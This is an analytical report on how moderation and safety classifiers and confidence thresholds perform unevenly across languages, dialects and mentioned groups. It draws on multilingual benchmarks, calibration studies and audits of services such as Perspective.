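Annotators in one language can agree with each other and still apply a different standard from annotators in another. Three professional annotators per language labeled RTP-LX, and de Wynter and colleagues report an average weighted kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial agreement, but it measures agreement only within each language, so readers can't use it to tell whether the Thai annotators were stricter than the German ones.

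Comparing judgments across countries requires people in each country to label the same content. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) did this in *Multi3Hate* with 300 memes, which they translated from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in each of five countries judged every meme, and the majority decided the label.

| Country | Memes labeled as hate speech |
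|---|---|
| United States | 51% |
| Mexico | 55% |
| Germany | 59% |
| India | 60% |
| China | 63% |

Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, while randomly mixed groups of annotators agreed on 79%. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). Seven people with ties to both the United States and India explained why those two countries disagreed. About 85% of their explanations were about culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, and 5% were about language errors.

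The published percentages imply that Indian annotators saw hate in about 63 memes that Americans considered harmless, and that Americans saw hate in about 36 that Indians considered harmless. A classifier that reproduced the American labels exactly would therefore have 65% recall and 76% precision when tested against the Indian labels. It would have made no mistakes by American standards, and giving each meme the same score in both languages would not improve these figures. An operator who saw only the recall and precision would probably conclude that the threshold was too high for Hindi or that the model was bad at Hindi.

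Indian annotators flagged 27 more memes overall, as if they had a lower cut-off on the same scale. Lowering the threshold could match that number, but it could not correct the remaining disagreements, because annotators in the two countries also rank the memes differently.

The problem also arises without translation. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels for the same English posts from several countries. Annotators from closely related countries agreed well, but those from culturally distant countries agreed less than random groups of annotators did.

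Kumar and colleagues avoid such differences by copying the English label to every translation. That suits a platform with one worldwide standard, but it cannot measure whether the standard fits local views. As a check, three annotators labeled 50 items per language in both English and translation. Their majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly on average, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.94. Japanese was lowest at 0.76. But the same people judged both versions, so this mainly tests whether the translation kept the meaning. On the translated texts, agreement between different annotators was much lower, from 0.33 in Dutch to 0.48 in Czech.

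A platform can separate the two causes by asking every language team to label one shared set of parallel items. If a recall gap disappears when all languages use the same team's labels, the annotators caused it; otherwise, the classifier or the translation did. The platform still has to decide whose standard to use in its policy, and a lower threshold in India is reasonable if that policy is based on local judgment.

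Plain labeling errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 20,000 texts are harmful and annotators wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 200 texts are then labeled harmful, half of them wrongly, and a perfect classifier appears to have 50% recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of its model's apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. The company behind the model has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic makes it plausible for any strong classifier. Majority votes help, and so does training annotators until they agree, as Tonneau and colleagues did before anyone labeled the main sample.

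### Finding the harm that a classifier missed

An operator can measure precision by labeling only flagged texts, but measuring recall also requires labels for texts below the threshold, where the missed harm is. If 0.5% of texts are harmful, an operator has to label about 20,000 random texts to find 100 harmful ones. HateDay has 20,000 tweets for each language or country, and the prevalence its annotators found implies roughly 340 hateful tweets from India and 40 from Kenya.

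An operator can save labels by sampling from each band of scores separately. Take a stream of a million comments with the same mix of scores and threats as the first invented example, and label 500 random comments from each band. A typical result would be:

| Harm score | Comments in band | Threats among 500 labeled | Comments each label represents | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 417 | 12 | 5,004 |
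| 0.75 | 11,900 | 126 | 23.8 | 2,999 |
| 0.30 | 81,300 | 7 | 162.6 | 1,138 |
| 0.02 | 900,800 | 0 or 1 | 1,801.6 | 0 or 1,802 |

If band $b$ contains $N_b$ comments and $h_b$ of the $n_b$ labeled ones are harmful, the estimate of recall at threshold $t$ is

$$\widehat{\text{recall}}(t) = \frac{\sum_{b \ge t} N_b\, h_b/n_b}{\sum_{b} N_b\, h_b/n_b}$$

where the upper sum covers only the bands at or above the threshold. Someone who forgot the weights would count 543 threats above 0.7 and seven below it, and report 99% recall. With the weights, the estimate is 88% if the bottom band yields no threat and 73% if it yields one. The true figure is 80%.

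A single label in the bottom band can thus move the result by 14 points, so that band needs the most labels even though nearly all of them will be "harmless". An operator gets the most precise estimate of the total number of threats by dividing the labels in proportion to $N_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$, where $p_b$ is a guess at the share of harmful texts in the band, perhaps from a small pilot. Here 61% of labels would go to the bottom band. With good guesses, 5,000 labels would give as precise an estimate of the total as about 25,000 labels on randomly chosen texts.

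Many research sets are sampled unevenly and have no weights to correct for it. For RTP-LX, de Wynter and colleagues chose English prompts by Perspective score, half of them openly toxic and half likely to lead to toxic text, and most of the finished set is harmful. Recall on RTP-LX therefore doesn't estimate recall on Reddit, and precision on it is close to meaningless, since a classifier that flagged everything would score well.

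Tonneau and colleagues measured how far such sets can mislead. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Lower prevalence explains some of the drop, because random guessing has an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts. That share was only 0.7% in the tweets, so 9.4% is still much better than chance.

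An operator can correct for prevalence by measuring recall and the false positive rate on a balanced set, then using them to calculate precision at the real stream's prevalence. This works only if the texts in the set are typical of that stream. A classifier has a higher false positive rate on a set full of hard negatives than on ordinary traffic, so the calculated precision will be too low. Labeling a random sample of the texts the system flags in use is a safer way to estimate precision.

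### How much a small test can prove

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 100 harmless Javanese texts. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 0% plus or minus 0%, which is absurd. The Wilson interval handles such cases. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ texts, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

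with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. When $\hat p = 0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{103.84} = 3.7\%.$$

The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 3.7%. In a stream with 0.5% prevalence and 80% recall, precision could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 100%. To bring the upper limit on the false positive rate down to 0.1%, the classifier would have to classify about 3,800 harmless texts without an error.

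Recall is just as uncertain. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 English threats, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 71% to 87%. If it catches 72 of 100 different threats in Javanese, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Parallel items make it possible to detect a difference between languages with a smaller sample. Suppose the 100 threats are the same in both languages, and the classifier catches 70 in both, ten only in English and two only in Javanese. Recall is again 80% and 72%, but the comparison now depends only on the 12 threats with different outcomes. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would be unusual if neither language were harder (p = 0.04). Du and colleagues apply the same principle by repeatedly redrawing their items at random, keeping each item's versions together, to see how much the gaps vary. If the sample was drawn by score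 band, an operator can redraw the labelled items within each band in the same way.

### Four multilingual test sets

The main multilingual sets make different choices on nearly all of these points.

| Set | Languages | Origin of texts | Harm categories | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 28 | Reddit prompts adapted by translators, plus native prompts | Eight, including insults, violence and self-harm | Three people per language |
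| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | English prompts and answers translated by GPT-4o | Llama Guard's categories, including hate and sex crimes | English labels copied to translations |
| BabelSafe | 13 language settings | Written by LLMs in each language from local AI rules | Different in each country's rules | Agreement of at least four of five LLMs |
| UbuntuGuard | 10 African languages, plus English | LLM dialogues based on African experts' questions, then Google Translate | Violations of policies on themes such as hate speech and misinformation | Set when the LLMs wrote each dialogue |

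PolyGuardPrompts and the adapted part of RTP-LX are the most suitable sets for comparing one threshold across languages, because their content is nearly the same in each language. RTP-LX has better translations and human labels, but few harmless prompts. PolyGuardPrompts has both harmful and harmless prompts, but it inherits English content and standards. *PL-Guard* (2025), a manually annotated Polish set, points out that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation and converts categories automatically. Those category labels also came partly from Llama Guard 3, so they are a poor test of that model.

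BabelSafe fits local rules better but is less comparable between languages. Its Turkish rules fall into six categories and its Brazilian rules into 19, and many of the rules concern duties such as human oversight rather than hate or threats. A recall gap between Turkish and Portuguese would therefore reflect differences in the rules as well as the language. Zhao and colleagues also discard every text on which fewer than four of the five LLMs agree. This makes the labels more consistent but probably removes many borderline texts, which are the most affected by the choice of threshold. In a check, native speakers' labels matched the LLM labels 81.6% of the time.

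*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers languages that the other test sets mostly ignore. Its dialogues are based on questions from a project with 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders in six countries. After native speakers had checked 20 examples in each of four languages, the team discarded translations that scored below 70% on an automatic quality measure. This filter kept all 435 Swahili test items but only 98 of the 388 Igbo ones. The remaining Igbo items are presumably the easiest to translate, so the test may overstate how well models perform in Igbo. Nyanja has just 39 items left, so a model that got all of them right could still have an error rate as high as 9%, compared with 0.9% for a perfect result in Swahili. The team acknowledges that a single quality cut-off may not mean the same thing in every language.

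## Measuring one threshold across languages

Two studies from late 2026 used parallel items to test confidence gates across languages, and their findings seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues found that correct answers outside English often miss the threshold, so people check them needlessly. Du and colleagues found that too many wrong answers reach the threshold.

### Correct answers that still go to a person

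Yao and colleagues took 1,000 voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE, a public dataset with the same requests in 51 languages, and sent all 51,000 versions to decision interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models chose among 59 intents for each request. Because the task was intent recognition, the results show how a model's confidence changes with language, but not how many threats a moderation system would miss.

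The team wrote down the sample, the models, the threshold of 0.9 and the main measure before sending any of these requests. With 50 languages to compare to English, a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could almost always find an impressive gap.

The main measure uses only the requests that a model answers correctly in both English and another language $L$. Among these, it compares how often each version passes the gate:

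$$d_L = P(\text{English version passes} \mid \text{both correct}) - P(\text{version in } L \text{ passes} \mid \text{both correct})$$

English passed more often than each of the 50 other languages on every interface, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the interface. The gap varied widely between languages. On OpenAI's model, it was 2 points for Japanese and 37 for Javanese.

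| Gate at 0.9 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap when both versions are correct | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
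| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

Accepted answers were rarely wrong in any language, so the threshold mostly affected non-English users by making them wait longer. OpenAI's model chose the right intent for 64% of Javanese requests, but the gate accepted only 27% of them. The identity for correct but deferred answers gives the share of all requests that went to a person even though the model had them right, which was about 39% in Javanese and 22% in English.

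Part of this gap is expected, because a calibrated model that is right less often in Javanese has to be less confident there, and some of its correct answers will get low scores along with the wrong ones. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated coverage as if 75% of answers were correct in every language, keeping each language's own pass rates for correct and wrong answers. Coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than in the average language, and English stayed ahead even when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same 5% error.

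Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal the problem on OpenAI's interface. No language's ECE differed from English's by more than 1.8 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. If a model gives every English answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and gives every Javanese answer 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero in both languages. A gate at 0.9 would accept every English answer and no Javanese ones.

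The gap in coverage between English and the other languages grew as the threshold rose, so an operator who raises the threshold to be careful also makes the service less equal. In a separate, exploratory sample of 150 requests, the gap on OpenAI's model averaged 6 points at a threshold of 0.7, 9 at 0.8, 12 at 0.9 and 15 at 0.95. Languages with little data and few software tools tended to do worst. At 0.9, the 12 languages in the lowest resource class in the sample were 17 points behind English, compared with 8 points for the seven in the highest class.

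In the main study, the question and the descriptions of the 59 options stayed in English while the request changed language, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users. Translating them into the user's language widened the average gap on OpenAI's model from 8.3 to 18.1 points. Coverage on that model fell from 53% to 27% in simplified Chinese and from 56% to 27% in Japanese, although accuracy hardly changed in either language. On the other two interfaces, translating the question had no detectable effect on the gap.

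An older kind of model, an XLM-RoBERTa classifier trained on MASSIVE's own examples in all its languages, had a much smaller average gap of 1.8 points. But it was overconfident in every language. It accepted 91% of English requests, and equal coverage is easier to achieve when a classifier accepts nearly everything. Among the requests it accepted, the error rate reached 13.9% in Khmer, the highest of any language.

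### Requests first written in African languages

In MASSIVE, English is the original and every other version is a translation. The gap could come from awkward translations, or from the models having seen the public English originals in training. To check this, Yao and colleagues used InjongoIntent, a dataset in which native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests. The dataset includes human English translations of 622 of these requests, so in this comparison English has the disadvantage of being translated.

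| Gate at 0.9 | Coverage, native / English | Accuracy, native / English | Gap when both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41% / 75% | 67% / 86% | 28.5 points |
| Microsoft | 33% / 80% | 53% / 88% | 33.4 points |
| Perplexity | 48% / 84% | 69% / 89% | 25.0 points |

English requests passed more often even when they were the translations, so poor translation out of English cannot fully explain the gap. With only 31 to 40 requests per language, the test shows the direction of the gap better than its size in any one language. The gaps are larger than in MASSIVE partly because all 16 languages are African, while MASSIVE's average includes German and Japanese.

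A larger exploratory check suggests that translation may still exaggerate the gap in some languages. The team machine-translated 640 native requests from each of five African languages into English. The English versions again passed more often in all five, but for Swahili on OpenAI's model the gap was only 5.7 points, compared with 25 points on MASSIVE. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different requests and different lists of intents, but it is still a reason to test on native Swahili before concluding that a gate serves Swahili speakers badly.

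(Translating each request into English before the gate, as some operators do, nearly closed the gap at 0.9 on MASSIVE.)

### Wrong answers that pass

Yao and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.9 and let the error rate vary, while Du and colleagues chose thresholds to meet a target error rate in English. For each of 25 open models, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then used that threshold on the same items in 13 other languages. The items came from 19 groups of tests on topics including reading, reasoning, intent recognition and harmful requests.

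| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
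| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

On average, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, 10% of the answers accepted at the English threshold were wrong, twice the intended 5%. The threshold accepted 80% of Tamil answers, compared with 86% of the English versions, but this reduction was too small to keep errors at the intended rate. The result held when the researchers chose the threshold on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half. Accepted answers were then 94.9% accurate in English and 92.5% accurate on average in the other languages.

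Confidence lagged furthest behind accuracy in Swahili, but the most errors got through in Tamil, where confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC for this separation fell from 0.895 on the English items to 0.853 on the Tamil versions. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences by one factor, can reduce the lag but doesn't improve this separation.

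The Tamil average also describes none of the 25 models well. The eight built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 base model lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. An operator can't assume that a particular model will be 90% accurate in Tamil at its English threshold, because its accuracy could be much higher or much lower depending on its base model.

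### Results on harmful and toxic text

Four of the 19 test groups concern safety, so they are the most relevant to moderation. The figures below are averages over the models and over the languages each test covers.

| Test | Task | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | Toxicity | 56.6% | −6.1 points | −1.3 points |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Harmful requests | 90.8% | −4.7 | −1.5 |
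| MultiJail (five languages) | Harmful requests | 84.0% | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench (five languages) | Harmful requests | 89.6% | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Swahili and Thai account for about 70% of the total accuracy loss on RTP-LX, with drops of 37 and 20 points. The other 11 languages lost roughly two points each on average. Across all the safety tests, accuracy in Swahili fell by 15 points but confidence fell by only about three, the largest mismatch for any type of task in any language. The 90.6% accuracy for Swahili at the English threshold covers all tasks, so a gate that handled only safety decisions would probably do worse.

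The models were right on only 56.6% of the English toxicity items, so a 37-point drop in Swahili would leave them right on about one in five. Most of RTP-LX is toxic, so the models probably labeled much of the toxic Swahili as harmless. But RTP-LX has different annotators for each language, so some of the drop may come from differences in how they judged toxicity. Each result is also based on at most 100 items per language, although a 37-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

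The Thai results are easier to interpret because the models also lost accuracy in Thai on PolyGuardPrompts, where all languages share the English labels. But they lost at most 7.5 points there, far fewer than 20. An operator checking whether an English threshold is safe in Thai would get very different impressions from the two tests.

### How one gate can be too cautious and too confident

The two studies ask different questions about the same kind of gate. Yao and colleagues' main measure looks at correct answers and asks how many pass. Du and colleagues look at the answers that pass and ask how many are correct. Both can get worse at once, as in this invented example with 100 requests in each language:

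| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 80 |
| Correct answers that pass | 76 | 63 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 4 | 7 |
| Coverage | 80% | 70% |
| Share of correct answers that pass | 84% | 79% |
| Selective error | 5% | 10% |

In the second language, the gate sends a larger share of correct answers to a person and accepts twice as many wrong ones. This happens when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, so more correct answers fall below the threshold and more wrong ones stay above it.

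The published results fit this pattern. At the 0.9 gate, OpenAI's model had a selective error of 5.1% in English and 8.1% in Javanese. The English figure is almost exactly the error level at which Du and colleagues set their English thresholds. In their tests, the gate accepted fewer answers in Tamil than in English. Both studies found lower coverage and more errors in their worst languages, but the sizes of these effects differed between the studies.

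Much of that difference comes from the task. Yao and colleagues also gave OpenAI's model 300 items per language from XNLI, the inference test. At a threshold of 0.9, the gate accepted 68% of the English answers, and 11% of those were wrong. In Urdu it accepted 47%, and 29% of those were wrong. At the same threshold, the model was fairly safe on voice commands in every language but unreliable on Urdu inference, even though the gate accepted far fewer answers in Urdu than in English.

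Moderation probably resembles natural-language inference more than voice commands, because harm often depends on what a text implies. A model can recognize the subject of a Swahili comment and still misjudge whether it is a threat. In Du and colleagues' results, confidence fell 56% as much as accuracy on MASSIVE's intents, 41% as much on XNLI, and only 30% as much on the safety tests. Yao and colleagues' finding that accepted answers are rarely wrong should therefore not reassure anyone about a moderation gate.

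Coverage or selective error alone can be badly misleading. The small open model laya-multilingual accepted 71% to 83% of XNLI answers in every language, so its coverage looked reasonably even, but up to 34% of the answers it accepted were wrong. An operator needs to know both measures for each language at the threshold in use.

### German tweets in Perspective

Both studies concern confidence gates. The clearest evidence on harm-score thresholds comes from *Toxic Bias*, an audit of Perspective by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024). In September 2022 they scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and about 0.023 in the others.

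To control for the possibility that Germans, Austrians and Swiss were simply ruder, the team machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the English translations.

Machine translation can tone down insults, which would lower the English scores for a reason unrelated to Perspective, but Italian tweets scored almost the same in English as in Italian. When the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German Wikipedia summaries, which are rarely insulting, also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages.

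A handful of values, each repeated to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of the German scores, while no single value was common in the other languages. This looks like a fault in the model. The researchers found no words or special characters that explained it.

To see what this meant for moderation, they simulated removing every tweet above a threshold, using 10,000 German tweets and their English translations. People have quoted two different results from this simulation:

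- At 0.7, the threshold that Perspective recommended according to the paper, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German.
- Across all the thresholds the team tried, the median increase was 430%, which the paper describes as more than four times.

The figures are compatible, because the ratio depends on the threshold. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) give only the average of four times in the abstract of the conference version. Lee then gives "four times" as the figure for the default threshold, where it should be ten, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from the institute of one of the researchers. Strictly, an increase of 430% means 5.3 times as many removals. The ratio at 0.7 is probably also the less stable of the two, since very few English translations would score that high and a small change in their number would change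 the ratio a lot.

Nobody labeled the tweets, so the audit has no precision or recall for either language and can't show how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes. Nogara and colleagues also report that the difference between the two scores was largest for the tweets with the highest German scores, with a correlation of 0.9. Part of that correlation is automatic, since the German score is used to calculate the difference. The audit does establish that a threshold of 0.7 was far stricter in German than in English for nearly the same content. It covers only Perspective's toxicity score, as the service worked in 2022 and 2023, and doesn't show how current classifiers treat German.

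### A guard model in 17 languages

Error rates by language are available for a current guard model from Astroware AI, the company behind HaloGuard 1.0. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes the model, which reads a chatbot's answer as it is being written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the guard gives a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. In every language, the multilingual version flags the answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675.

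The team tested it on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 1,709 in each of 17 languages. Of these answers, 16.6% are unsafe. The precision figures below are calculated from that share and the published error rates.

| Language | False positive rate | Unsafe answers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 80% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 78% |
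| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 75% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 64% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 55% |

The guard missed about 13 unsafe answers in English and 63 in Hindi, out of roughly 284 in each language. The 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates are far apart, at about 3% to 8% in English and 18% to 27% in Hindi, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference looks smaller in summary figures. Overall accuracy falls from about 95% in English to 86% in Hindi while the miss rate rises almost fivefold, and the average miss rate across all 17 languages is only 7.5%.

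The guard performed better in Spanish than in English. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, was 88.4 in Spanish and 87.1 in English.

In Hindi the guard both misses more unsafe answers and flags more harmless ones. A different threshold could reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. By contrast, Perspective's German scores were consistently too high, so a higher threshold for German would have prevented at least some of the resulting errors.

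The guard had two advantages on this test, so the test's difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the Hindi result. Its training data included Hindi conversations from PolyGuardMix, a collection by the same team that built the benchmark. Lenin and colleagues then generated more training examples from the kinds of mistakes the guard had made on the benchmark. It could well do worse on unfamiliar Hindi text. However, some apparent errors may be translations that no longer fit the label copied from English. The guard also has only 0.8 billion parameters, and a larger model might handle Hindi better.

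The precision figures are also inflated, because one in six answers in the test is unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 17% in English and 6% in Hindi.

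## Measuring one threshold across dialects and the groups a text mentions

Within a single language, one threshold can treat people unequally for two reasons. A classifier may give higher scores to a dialect, which affects the people who write in it whatever their subject. It may also give higher scores to texts that mention a certain group, such as Muslims or gay people, which affects anyone who writes about that group. The two problems often overlap, because people write about groups they belong to, but they need different tests. Researchers can test for the first by comparing scores for the same message in different dialects, and for the second by changing only the group that a text mentions.

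### Who is writing

Two papers from 2019 documented the problem for African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets. With every set, the classifiers tended to label AAE tweets abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

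In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that one of their classifiers flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE, at 94% against 88%. Both can be true only if annotators had labeled nearly nine in ten of the AAE tweets offensive, so that the classifier was usually right to flag them by the annotators' standard.

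That standard was part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told new annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The false positive rate may therefore have been even higher than 46%, since some of the AAE tweets that counted as offensive were probably harmless. Subject matter may also have contributed. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common among abusive tweets in one dataset, one of them strongly associated with AAE.

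Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, kept the subject constant by comparing versions of the same sentences. They took 380 English sentences from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtle hate and harmless statements about minorities, and produced versions in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. For the English dialects, they used software that applies linguistic rules to Standard English. Five language models then rated every version from 1 (harmless) to 5 (threats, incitement or severe hate).

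| Model | Toxic sentences (4 or 5) rated lower in English dialects | Harmless sentences (1 or 2) rated higher in English dialects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.2% | 24.3% |

Here dialect mostly lowered the scores of toxic sentences, whereas the worry in 2019 was that it raised scores. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more toxic sentences. For GPT-4.1, switching to an English dialect lowered toxic ratings about as often as translating the sentence into the standard form of another language did (50% on average). These figures exaggerate the effect. Ratings of 5 can only fall and ratings of 1 can only rise, so random variation would produce changes in both columns. The figures also include drops from 5 to 4, which make no difference at a threshold of 4.

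In this test, agreement with human labels was almost as high for AAE as for Standard English. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2 in AAE and 66.1 in Standard English, and Mistral-Nemo scored 69.8 and 70.0. This doesn't show that the problem Sap and colleagues described in 2019 has gone away. They found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Words like "ass" caused much of the problem, and rules that turn a standard sentence into a dialect probably don't add them. A test on tweets written by AAE speakers and labeled by other AAE speakers would be more convincing.

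Ratings can be consistent across dialects and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the five models, and its ratings for dialects typically differed from those for the standard variety by about 0.4 points. But its ratings were also the furthest from the human labels, differing from them by about 1.7 points on the same scale.

### Regional languages and the ranking of errors

Speakers of Indonesia's regional languages are in a similar position to dialect speakers, because developers may tune a system on the national language and use it for everyone. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on parallel texts in Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Makassarese. Native speakers translated the texts into the regional languages, and the tasks were recognizing sentiment and emotion, not harm.

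On the two sentiment datasets, expected calibration error was 3.6 and 2.0 points lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian, although the researchers had predicted it would be higher. On the emotion dataset, the difference was not significant. Jev's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy, whereas the confidence of the models Du and colleagues tested fell only half as much as their accuracy.

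A confidence gate would still have worked less well. To measure this, Fadli and colleagues sorted Jev's $N$ answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the top $k$ for every $k$, and averaged the results:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{risk}(k)$$

The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.039 to 0.090 higher in the regional languages across all three datasets. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages, so a threshold tuned on Indonesian removes fewer errors there for each case it defers.

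Part of the increase may come from Jev making more mistakes in the regional languages. Its accuracy in Buginese, the worst case, was 37 points lower than on the Indonesian originals. AURC rises with the error rate even when a model ranks every wrong answer below every correct one. With that ranking, AURC is about 0.005 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.05 when 30% are. Whatever the cause, the effect on an operator is much the same, because more of the accepted answers are wrong at any given coverage, and calibration error can stay steady while this happens.

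### Who is written about

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. They used four English datasets and compared texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. They applied a threshold of 0.5 to the highest relevant score that a service returned for each text. The results describe the services as they were from March to August 2024.

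ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open insults. Civil Comments, a set of longer comments from news sites, and HateXplain, a set of short social media posts, contain more explicit hate. Each cell below shows the false positive rate, then the share of hateful texts the service missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
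|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably an error in the paper. The accuracy that the paper gives for the same test, 70.3%, implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

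Perspective's false positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen, 3.3% on Civil Comments and 42.3% on HateXplain. Jigsaw could have truthfully advertised any of these figures, but a customer would have learned little from it about their own traffic. On ToxiGen, where the rate was lowest, Perspective missed three quarters of the hate. For ToxiGen and Civil Comments, the team also kept only texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed many borderline cases. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage on that dataset.

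### When the threshold is in the wrong place

Hartmann and colleagues found that AUROC was usually higher than accuracy. They suggest that badly chosen thresholds may be part of the reason, since accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUROC of 82.9% but an accuracy of 61.6%. It ranked most hateful statements above most harmless ones but scored three quarters of the hateful ones below 0.5.

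Some gap between the two measures is normal, though, even with the best threshold. If half of the texts are harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 82.9% then allows an accuracy of about 75%. By this estimate, a lower threshold would have gained Perspective about 13 points on ToxiGen, and the remaining 8 points of the gap would have stayed whatever the threshold.

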